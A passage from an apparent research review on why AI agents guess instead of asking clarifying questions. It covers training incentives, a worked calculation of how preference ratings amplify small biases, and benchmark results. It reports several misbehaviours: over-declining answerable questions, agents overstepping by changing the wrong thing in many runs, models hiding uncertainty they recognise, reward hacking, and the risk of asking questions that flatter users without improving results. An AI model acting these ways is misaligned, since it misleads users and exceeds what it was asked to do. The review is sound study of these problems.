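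The added problems usually lowered accuracy on solvable mathematics by up to five points, and by as much as ten on one set of 40 competition problems. The models may also have become too ready to decline. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 9% of unanswerable factual questions to declining 99%, and it might have begun to decline answerable ones too. The answerable questions in the tests were all in mathematics, so they don't show whether this happened.

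Much of the decline in abstaining, then, came from training only on solvable problems. Adding unanswerable problems would not have been enough to prevent it. An ordinary checker has no right answer to compare with replies to those problems, so it would give every attempt zero and the model would learn nothing. Shi and colleagues' rule worked because it treated "I don't know" as the right response.

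An agent task with a missing fact doesn't need a special rule of this kind, because the user can supply the fact. A developer could in principle keep the same grader and add incomplete tasks and someone to answer questions about them. Li and colleagues had both, but their model asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous questions. Since 84% of the questions in their data were clear, most of the training rewarded answering at once. Using outcome rewards to teach an agent to ask seems to require better tasks, but these may not be enough.

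Models also seem to stop asking sooner when they are trained with impatient users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares models trained with patient simulated users and with impatient ones, who may end a conversation early. Both models learned to ask, but stopped too soon when tested with patient users. The model trained with patient users obtained 1.86 fewer answers when it could decide when to stop than when it had to ask a fixed number of questions, and the model trained with impatient users obtained 4.78 fewer.

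Outcome rewards can't be the only cause, since models lose some of their readiness to abstain before developers apply them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu became much less likely to abstain when a question lacked necessary context in the first stage after pretraining, when the model imitates example replies and receives no rewards. They suspect that the examples included too few such questions. A model can thus learn to answer incomplete requests just by imitating replies to complete ones.

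### What outsiders can know about frontier models

The companies that build the most capable models mostly don't publish which training tasks they use, how many of those tasks leave out information the model needs, or whether anyone answers the model's questions during training. The experiments with open models show what outcome rewards can do under known conditions, but not what conditions OpenAI, Anthropic or Google used to train their models.

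Tests of finished models give mixed evidence. OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, yet o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*, close to the 69% for its earlier GPT-4o. This suggests that heavy use of outcome rewards doesn't always destroy the habit of abstaining. OpenAI may have taken steps to preserve the habit, or included training problems that rewarded abstaining. Outsiders can't tell without a copy of o1 from before its reinforcement learning.

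Sun and colleagues' tests also suggest that reasoning training has no simple effect. On vague programming tasks, GPT-5 kept the user's effort low in 36.6% of sessions, while GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning stage, did so in 11.4%. Some of that gap must reflect GPT-5's greater skill, because a wrong answer given without asking a question counts against the score. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

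Frontier agents may also have less trouble discovering that questions help. This is hardest for a model that almost never asks, like the one Li and colleagues started with, but Claude Code, for example, already asks questions on complex tasks. Even a modest number of incomplete tasks with a user who answers could give such an agent enough questions to learn from. To check whether its own training discourages asking, a developer could save copies of the model from before and after the reinforcement learning stage and test both on the same incomplete tasks, with the same harness and a user who answers.

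## Preference ratings that favour an answer over a question

Developers can use a program to test a patch, but they rely on preference ratings to judge whether a travel plan suits the traveller or whether advice is good. If the raters, whether people or models, tend to prefer an attempted answer to a clarifying question, the ratings will discourage agents from asking.

### From ratings to behaviour

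*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) describes the usual stages of RLHF. Developers first train a model to imitate good replies. They then train a separate reward model to predict which of two replies raters will prefer. Finally, the first model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, a penalty keeps the first model close to its starting version, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reference policy.

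The reward model has to turn choices into scores. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B depends only on d, the difference between their scores:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 1 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted splits match the raters' choices as closely as possible. A clarifying question therefore gets a low score if raters usually preferred another reply. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs of replies, without a separate reward model.

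Raters usually see very little of the conversation around a reply. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, includes instructions for a model judge to score each of two replies, given the conversation so far and the user's latest message. Suppose the message is the request about quick pit stops. One reply reports the number of stops under 25 seconds, and the other asks how short a stop has to be. The user meant 22 seconds, but that isn't in the judge's input, so the first reply looks complete. The input also doesn't include the correct count that the second reply would have led to.

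### What a rater can't see

Herlihy and colleagues based their 2024 explanation of guessing on this missing information. They describe RLHF as a search for the policy with the highest average value of

U(goal, request, reply).

Here U is the usefulness of a single reply, and the goals and requests come from the developer's rating sessions. What users need is a policy that maximises

U(goal, request, whole conversation),

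averaged over their own goals and requests.

A policy can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The first measure leaves out later turns, where the value of a question appears. The rater also has to guess the user's goal, and a rater who makes the same wrong guess as the model will mistake a wrong answer for a right one. Herlihy and colleagues also cite evidence that raters like long replies more than users do, and a long reply can cover several readings of a vague request.

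They illustrated the timing problem with simulated film recommendations. Each user had up to four requirements but mentioned only some of them, and a model playing the user revealed the others only if asked. Recommendations scored higher the more requirements they met. A clarifying question scored zero at first because it recommended no films. One turn later, conversations that opened with a question scored much better than direct answers, especially when the original request contained at most one requirement. A rater who stopped after the first reply would have seen no benefit from asking. But the simulated users were patient and truthful, and no human raters took part, so the simulation can't show that real ratings have this effect.

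Ratings could also fail to teach models to ask if raters seldom see a case where a question is the best reply. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that clear requests are over-represented in rating sessions, which would make such cases rare. A model trained on these comparisons would learn little about when to ask, even if raters judged every question perfectly.

Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to estimate how often real requests have serious gaps. A model labelled more than 23% of the sample as severely underspecified, meaning that an important missing fact made the request hard to answer well. One user, for example, asked why a friend barely talked to them any more. The researchers had checked the labelling model only on artificial requests, so the true share may be higher or lower.

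They also sorted GPT-4's replies into seven types: direct answers, hedges that gave several conditional answers, sets of up to three questions, "interrogations" with more than three, refusals, blank replies and a miscellaneous category. GPT-4 hedged and asked questions more often as requests became vaguer, but direct answers remained by far the most common type, even for severely underspecified requests.

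GPT-4 dates from 2023, but later studies found similar behaviour in other models. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025), which uses longer conversations, found that ten models tended to answer too early. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, but when asked for an answer, the models almost always gave one. The Claude models asked the most clarifying questions, but included one in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

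Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide uncertainty when expressing it doesn't earn a high reward. Neither they nor Herlihy and colleagues compared a model before and after preference training, so their results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it. Su and Cardie also told the models to answer the questions directly, which itself gave them a reason not to ask for clarification. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition of ambiguity came from a general tendency to call questions ambiguous.

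### How a small preference grows

Raters don't have to dislike questions strongly for training to remove them. Suppose that raters compare an answer with a question and choose the answer 60 times in 100. By the formula above, the difference in score is

d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405.

The last stage of training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. *It Helps to Take a Second Opinion* (2025) gives the resulting link between a reply's reward and its probability, which holds up to a constant for each prompt:

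reward = β × ln(new probability / reference probability).

Subtracting this equation for the question from the same equation for the answer removes the constant and shows that training divides the odds of asking by e^(d/β). With β at 0.1, a common choice, this factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference policy asks in 20% of its replies, training lowers the odds of asking from 0.25 to about 0.0043. The trained model then asks in about 0.4% of its replies, although raters preferred the question two times in five.

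The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| How often raters choose the answer | β | Rate of asking after training, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 in 100 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 60 in 100 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 52 in 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 40 in 100 | 0.1 | 94% |

As the last row shows, training would exaggerate a small preference for questions just as much.

The calculation assumes that all answers get one score and all questions another, that the reward model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the best possible policy. It also assumes, probably least realistically, that the split is 60–40 for every request. A reward model scores a reply together with its prompt, so it can score questions differently for clear and vague requests. If raters favoured answers to clear requests and questions about vague ones, and the reward model learned the difference,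 preference training would teach the model when to ask. Training does harm if raters lean towards answers even when the request is vague, or if the reward model wrongly extends a preference for answers from clear requests to vague ones.

A 60–40 split need not reflect a firm opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often construct a preference on the spot, and that some take "helpful" to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. They didn't examine clarifying questions, but a rater who wants information will find very little to reward in one. Random inconsistency pulls a split towards 50–50, which weakens the effect. But if raters' passing impressions mostly favour answers,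 training will exaggerate that leaning as it would a considered preference.

### Questions before and after preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, looked in rated data for a preference against questions, then measured how training on ratings affected models. They were studying how people in conversation make sure they understand each other. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, a model saw the conversation so far and wrote its own version of that message.

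GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages, marking clarifying questions (which resolve doubt about something already said), follow-up questions (which ask for related information) and bare acknowledgements such as "I see". Because the human and the model responded to the same conversation, the researchers could compare how often they asked and whether they asked at the same points.

GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions in the support and persuasion conversations. In the English lessons, it asked them in 0.6% of its messages, while the teachers asked them in 3.8% of theirs.

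Shaikh and colleagues then searched UltraFeedback, a large set of rated replies that developers use for preference training. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. If questions occurred independently in the two replies of a pair, then when only one reply contained a question, the other would have been preferred about 58% of the time. That is close to the 60% in the calculation above. They also give 18.35% as the share for the whole dataset, which suggests either a mistake or a different way of counting.

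These figures are weak evidence about how people judge clarifying questions. A model supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. The search counted every question, including offers of more help at the end of complete answers and questions in story dialogue. Replies that contained questions may also have lost for unrelated reasons. For example, if weaker models asked more questions, their replies would have lost more often even if the rater did not penalize questions.

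Shaikh and colleagues next trained Mistral 7B, an open model, in the usual order, first to imitate example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They saved ten copies of the model during each stage. They tested each copy on the emotional support conversations and used Cohen's kappa to measure its agreement with the human supporters. On the scale used here, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

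Agreement showed no trend during the imitation stage. During DPO it fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements. Even a small decline can produce correlations this strong if it is steady. All ten copies came from a single run. The researchers started DPO from the copy with the highest agreement, so its high score may have been partly luck, although luck would explain an early drop better than a steady decline.

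Most of these limits would matter less if models trained on human ratings behaved the same way. Shaikh and colleagues tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on three collections of human feedback. Those researchers used either DPO or Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method that Shi and colleagues used for their mathematics problems. The table shows the results for the emotional support conversations.

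| | After imitation | After DPO | After PPO | Human supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a follow-up question | 15.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 27.9% |
| Messages with a clarifying question | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Agreement with humans on follow-up questions | 19 | 12 | 13 | 36 |
| Agreement with humans on clarifying questions | 14 | 5 | 7 | 48 |

The figures for agreement between humans come from a smaller comparison, in which two counsellors each wrote the next message for the same 50 conversations. Only four of their messages contained clarifying questions, so the figure of 48 is very uncertain.

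Follow-up questions became clearly less common after preference training, but the rate of clarifying questions hardly changed, falling slightly with DPO and rising slightly with PPO. The earlier imitation stage had changed it more than either method, from 3.0% to 2.2%. Each collection of support conversations contained roughly 1,100 supporter messages, so the rise after PPO was about four messages. Mistral's rate also rose during DPO, from 0.5% to 0.9%.

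Agreement with the human supporters fell in every comparison, including those where models asked slightly more clarifying questions. The results on the number of questions are weaker and don't show that preference ratings made models ask fewer. Training seems to have moved the questions to points where a person would not have asked them. This is still a problem for users, because a badly timed question interrupts them without clearing up what was unclear.

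A model can ask often and still ask at the wrong times. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, an agent left to its usual behaviour asked questions in 52% of the dialogues that didn't need any, and asked none in 74% of those that did. Its answers were no more accurate than those of an agent that never asked. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up where necessary, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its messages to 42%, well above the human rate. However, it agreed with the human supporters about when to ask clarifying questions slightly less than would be expected by chance.

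The Mistral experiment also showed a much smaller effect than the calculation in the previous section. With β at 0.1 and a 58% preference for replies without questions, the formula would cut the odds of asking about thirtyfold. After DPO on UltraFeedback, the share of Mistral's support messages with follow-up questions fell only from 20% to 16%, which reduces the odds by about a quarter. The test conversations were unlike most of the training prompts, and three passes through the data may have left the model far from the best possible policy. The formula is better understood as a limit that training approaches under ideal conditions.

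### Whether reward models and judges mark questions down

To settle the matter, researchers could give reward models and model judges an underspecified request with two replies, a good question and a plausible guess, and see which they rate higher. Researchers have tested these systems for many other biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve, including biases related to length, sycophancy and reply order, and finds that even strong judges remain susceptible to several. None of the twelve concerns clarifying questions.

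Model judges' preference for longer replies may lead them to favour an answer over a clarifying question, which is usually short. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that model judges favour longer replies more strongly than people do, and that reward models share this tendency. Herlihy and colleagues found that GPT-4's direct answers to severely underspecified requests were the longest replies of all, because the model added explanations or extra recommendations. A judge that rewards length would therefore tend to favour guesses in the cases where a question would help most.

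Rating rules can favour shorter replies, so length does not always help a guess. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told human raters to penalise unnecessary length and to choose the shorter reply when two were otherwise tied. The tie-break rule would help a question only if the rater already considered it as good as the answer.

*Dataset Featurization* (2025) describes a simple model that predicts human preferences from features of the replies. In HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons published by Anthropic, replies that "implied a misunderstanding" scored lower. In another collection, SHP, longer and more direct replies scored higher. A question that admits doubt might score worse on all three counts. But a reply that answers the wrong question can also imply a misunderstanding, and penalising that would favour asking.

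Preference training has also had to discourage questions in one case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a way to add penalties during training when a model finds undesirable ways to raise its score. In a counselling task, one penalty applied to replies that overwhelmed the person seeking help by asking two or more distinct questions at once. The penalty suggests that the reward model had been scoring such replies highly, or at least had not been marking them down enough. Counsellors are supposed to ask questions, so a reward model trained on counselling may value questions more than one trained on general requests.

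Judges can recognise a useful question if they are told which details are missing. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the judge gets a list of the missing details and gives a higher reward to a question that targets them than to an early answer. An ordinary judge has no such list, so it would have to identify what is missing before it could recognise that the question is useful.

A direct test would need two versions of each request, one complete and one missing an important fact, and the same two replies for both, an answer and a clarifying question. The replies should be similar in length so that a preference for long replies couldn't decide the result. A good judge would choose the answer for the complete request and the question for the incomplete one. A judge that chose the answer both times would be artificially penalizing questions. Having human raters make the same comparisons would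 show whether the judge had learned this preference from people or added it.

### Ratings by people who answered the questions

If the problem with ratings is that raters judge a question before seeing its results, developers could let them judge the whole exchange. An experiment by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, shows how people might respond. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions from an assistant before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away.

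Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference that the request left open. The smart lock, for instance, had to be installed within a week, but users could choose whether to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked only about preferences. Its recommendation then followed the participant's answers, and any preferences it hadn't asked about were set at random. Every participant saw three recommendations, one that met all the requirements and two that each broke one, for example by choosing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

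| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Recommendations with an error accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Errors that participants named in a written request | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt that it understood their requirements and preferences better. They also asked for fewer changes based on personal taste, which suggests that the questions had already brought out those preferences. This gives some support to the idea that people value questions more once they see the result. But participants never compared a question with an answer, so the experiment doesn't test how they would have rated the question on its own.

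The same people spent about a third less time reviewing the recommendations and felt less need to double-check them, although they didn't report significantly more trust in the assistant. They also accepted more recommendations that broke a requirement. The difference in how often they named errors was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that questions made people worse at finding them. When participants later said they had noticed the specific error in a faulty recommendation, they had still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time.

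Participants were most likely to accept a recommendation containing an error when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of these recommendations, against 43% when the error was elsewhere. In the smart lock example, someone who had chosen to install the lock themselves might see that the recommendation respected this choice and overlook the two-week delivery.

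Suppose a developer used acceptance as the reward for a whole exchange. Correct recommendations would still do better than faulty ones, by 24 percentage points when the agent asked questions and 22 when it didn't, so the reward could still teach an agent to avoid errors. But asking first would raise the reward by 13 to 15 points whether or not the recommendation was correct. At these rates, an agent that asked questions and then made an error in half its recommendations would have 64% accepted unchanged, compared with 61% for an agent that never asked and never made an error.

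Some of that advantage is deserved, because the recommendations that followed questions fitted people's preferences better. The rest would be an undeserved bonus for asking, whereas single-reply ratings artificially penalise it. An agent trained on such ratings might learn to ask questions that made users feel understood without improving the result. Zheng and colleagues can't show how large this risk is, because they chose questions that mattered to the decision and always used the answers. They also tested only hypothetical decisions, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money.

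Developers would therefore need to check the result separately from the user's satisfaction. The user is the best judge of whether a recommendation fits their preferences, but a program or another person can check a delivery date against a deadline. Scoring can also err in the opposite direction. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) evaluates whole conversations and deducts points for irrelevant questions and wrong assumptions. A flat penalty for irrelevant questions would have pushed models towards assumptions, so the penalty starts low and grows as the user reveals more. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead rates a question by the answer it leads to, and the direct answer wins any tie.

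Using raters who read the exchange but didn't take part in it might also help. This would work if people check the recommendation less carefully because answering questions makes them feel that the matter is settled. It would work less well if they check less because the recommendation mentions their choices and so looks carefully considered, since an outside rater would see those mentions too. Zheng and colleagues always combined the questions with a tailored recommendation, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. Adding a group that answered questions but got an untailored recommendation would help separate them.

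## What agents do when they are able to ask

An agent may guess because it doesn't notice missing information, because it notices but carries on anyway, or because its harness discourages questions. Training that penalises questions would most directly produce an agent that notices a gap and carries on. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by removing a fact from a task, giving the agent someone to ask, and recording what it does.

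### Tasks where guessing fails

HiL-Bench, the source of the pit-stop example, has 300 tasks of this kind. Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, took half from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The other half come from BIRD, a collection of questions that an agent answers by querying a database. Human annotators planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, an average of 3.8 per task. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, like the meaning of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous phrases, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

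Agents can't find most of these gaps by reading the request. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the description of each database task and could ask questions but not access the database, its questions resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. An agent that asks all its questions before exploring will therefore miss most of the information it needs.

The agent asks by calling a tool, which uses the open model Llama 3.3 70B to compare the question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one. In a check against human labels, the tool recognised 91% of the valid questions.

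To score the questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolved. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This average stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so an agent can't get a high score by asking about everything. If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them with fifty questions, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

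The table gives results for three of the models. An agent passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model and type of task | Passed with all facts supplied | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
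| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |

Pass rates fall so sharply partly because of how the researchers chose the gaps. They kept only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing, and they also rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as port 8080 for a web server. Real requests include many gaps that an agent can safely fill itself, so these pass rates don't show how often guessing fails in real use.

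The pass rates also make the agents seem to ask less often than they did, because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. Suppose an agent had a 61% chance of filling each of four gaps, independently of the others. It would fill all four in 14% of its attempts, and with three attempts at each task, it would pass at least once on about 36% of the tasks. That is close to Claude's 39% on databases, even though this agent would be asking about most of what it needed to know.

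Recall and precision are more informative measures of asking, and they reveal different problems in different models. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task when it needed about four answers. On software tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average of 3.6 gaps, but only about a quarter were relevant. Removing a penalty for asking might help GPT-5.4. It would do little for Claude, which struggled on these tasks to work out what to ask. Some of Claude's questions, though, may have failed only because the tool was strict.

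Newer models have improved unevenly. Across both types of task, GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the gaps, up from 25% for GPT-5.4, while the precision of its questions stayed at 53%. Its pass rate on software tasks rose from 1% to 32%. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 50% of the gaps, compared with 49% for its predecessor. OpenAI's model evidently became much more likely to ask about the right things within one generation, but it isn't clear from the results what OpenAI changed.

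### When some gaps don't matter

A good agent should leave some questions unasked. HiL-Bench can't test this well because every gap in it is critical. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, includes gaps of varying importance. The researchers had a model delete one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then had agents try each incomplete task several times without help. They selected 285 of these tasks. Agents always failed 121, sometimes passed 94, and reliably passed the other 70 by working out what was missing.

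The researchers then gave five models a tool for questioning a simulated user who had seen the original instructions. The share of runs in which a model asked anything ranged from 0% to 97% and depended heavily on the type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of its runs on MCP-Atlas, where agents combine tools from various services, and in 79% on office tasks from TheAgentCompany, but in only 11% on software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in at least 81% of its runs on all three benchmarks.

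Answers helped most on MCP-Atlas, where Claude Opus 4.5 passed 47% of the incomplete tasks without a user to ask and 78% with one, while GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%. The gains were almost equal, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per run. It was probably over-asking, because it asked in 97% of runs even though agents in the earlier trials had reliably filled the gaps in 20 of the 100 tasks on their own. Even if every run without a question was on one of those 20 tasks, GPT-5.2 still asked in more than four fifths of its runs on them.

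The same habit helped on software tasks. GPT-5.2's pass rate rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked, stayed at 79%. Sonnet had passed 96% of the original tasks, so asking would probably have helped it too.

Another experiment in *LHAW* comes close to varying how much a question inconveniences the user. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks with the same tool and the same simulated user, but changed how the system prompt described the user. In one version, the user was waiting beside the agent to answer questions. In another, the user was available but working on something else. In the third, the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only if it would otherwise get a fact wrong.

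| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average progress through the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

Sonnet asked the busy executive 124 questions and the waiting user 266. The additional 142 questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 points each, compared with 0.13 points for each question to the executive. Sonnet seems to have kept some of its more useful questions when the user was busy. It asked least often when the user was busy and the gap was harmless (0.22 times per run), and most often when the user was waiting and the gap was critical (0.99 times per run).

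Sonnet can therefore adjust its questions, at least roughly, to what it is told about the user's time. But the waiting user's prompt also included an instruction not to guess, and the executive's included one to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Some of the difference must come from Sonnet following those instructions rather than making a judgement about the user's time.

### Agents that have to be told to ask

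An earlier experiment shows how much some models depended on being told to ask. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten 500 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, removing much of their detail. It tested six models with the full report, with the short report alone, and with the short report plus a simulated user. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, was given the full report and was told which files needed changing. If asked about anything else, it replied that it didn't have the information.

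The researchers had to require the models to ask questions in the third setting, because otherwise the models went ahead without asking on most problems. Once they asked, the models solved up to 74% more problems than with the short report alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own full-report rate.

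Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether models could tell the full reports from the shortened ones. Most did this poorly even when encouraged to ask, and changing the prompt had only a limited effect. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%. These two could recognise an incomplete report but didn't normally act on this unless the prompt encouraged them to.

In some runs, Qwen 3 Coder asked where to find the faulty code, got the answer, and then searched the project anyway until it found the same place. It solved 52% of the problems where it had obtained the location, compared with 55% of the others. The researchers think it was following a fixed routine for problems in the style of SWE-bench. Heavy training on similar tasks could produce such a routine, but the researchers didn't test where it came from.

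The shortened reports are vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include error messages and code fragments. The simulated user also gave agents file locations that the original reporter might not have known. The experiment therefore supports the claim that answers can help, but it is weaker evidence of how much they would help real programmers.

### The same model in different harnesses

If harnesses discourage questions, a model should ask more in some harnesses than in others when nothing else changes. AM-Bench tests this directly. Huang and colleagues prepared seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, context or constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times per version, or 20,160 runs in all. The models included two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 and are the most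 recent group in any of these experiments.

When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for information or permission in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. NullClaw therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between harnesses. Without it, average request rates vary more between models than between harnesses.

Agents using NullClaw made requests in more runs than agents in the other harnesses, especially when instructions were incomplete. The difference was about 6 percentage points with complete instructions and 17 points with incomplete ones. Huang and colleagues don't isolate the cause. NullClaw restricted the agent to its own workspace and allowed only certain commands, while Codex ran with approvals and other safeguards switched off. The figures include requests for permission, so NullClaw's tighter limits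 might explain some of the difference.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, also ran two of the models they tested in more than one harness. Their 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service, involve running and maintaining software systems. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of model and harness, with no simulated user to answer questions.

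| Model | Runs with a question or request in one harness | In another harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (Huang and colleagues) | NullClaw: 47.3% | OpenClaw: 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Huang and colleagues) | NullClaw: 10.5% | OpenClaw: 19.4% |
| Codex-5.1-mini (Ji and colleagues) | Codex: 31.8% | OpenCode: 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Ji and colleagues) | Claude Code: 44.5% | OpenCode: 38.3% |

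A harness can evidently have a very large effect on how often a model asks, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw made DeepSeek V4 Pro ask about sixteen times as often and GPT-5.6 Sol about half as often, so the difference between the harnesses can't simply be that one of them suppresses questions.

Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in the Codex harness than in OpenCode because Codex has an explicit tool for questioning the user, and they advise developers to choose harnesses with such a tool. The tool is a plausible cause, but the two harnesses also differ in other ways, and the extra questions didn't make the agent safer. It changed the wrong thing or changed more than it should have in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. It did exactly the right thing in 15.5% of runs in Codex, compared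 with 25.3% in OpenCode. Many of the extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions instead of mistakes. Some of them might have led to successes if they had been answered, but this benchmark couldn't measure that.

Across all five combinations, agents overstepped in 27% to 46% of runs. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gives more prominence to 56% to 68%, the rate among only the runs in which the agent acted.

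### What the missing answers would have been worth

Nobody answered the requests in AM-Bench either, but Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. Whenever an agent made a request, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of three runs by the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Runs without a request kept their actual result. The estimated gain is therefore

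share of runs with a request × average improvement in those runs.

An agent succeeds here if it finishes the task without breaking any of the intended constraints. When the goal was missing, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs and made a request in 31.8%. Replacing the results of the runs that included a request raised the success rate of those runs by about 76 points, for an overall gain of 24.1 points (0.318 × 76, calculated from unrounded figures). Many of these requests were sensible. In one task about permissions for a shared directory, the agent looked up the rules, then stopped and asked which permissions the user wanted.

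When constraints were missing, the estimated gain was only 3.2 points because agents asked in just 4.9% of runs. The runs in which they did ask improved by about 65 points on average. If agents had asked as often as they did about missing goals, and each request had helped as much, the gain would have been about 21 points. Results were similar for ambiguous constraints, where agents asked in 5.8% of runs and the gain was 3.1 points.

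The estimate is generous in some ways. It assumes that the answer to any question, however narrow, supplies everything missing from the instructions, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. It also leaves out any violation the agent committed before asking. But it doesn't count questions an agent might have asked if it had expected a reply.

The agents rarely asked about missing constraints, but this is weak evidence of reluctance, because they often had no way to know that a constraint existed. In the scheduling task, the version with missing constraints dropped the ban on opening private profiles and certain validation files, removed the warnings from the tool descriptions, and told the agent to use any such material that looked useful. An agent that followed these instructions would have broken a rule it had never seen. No run in this condition succeeded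 on any task. When constraints are hidden this completely, the user or the harness has to state them, because even an agent willing to ask would not know what to ask.

### Failing to notice, or carrying on

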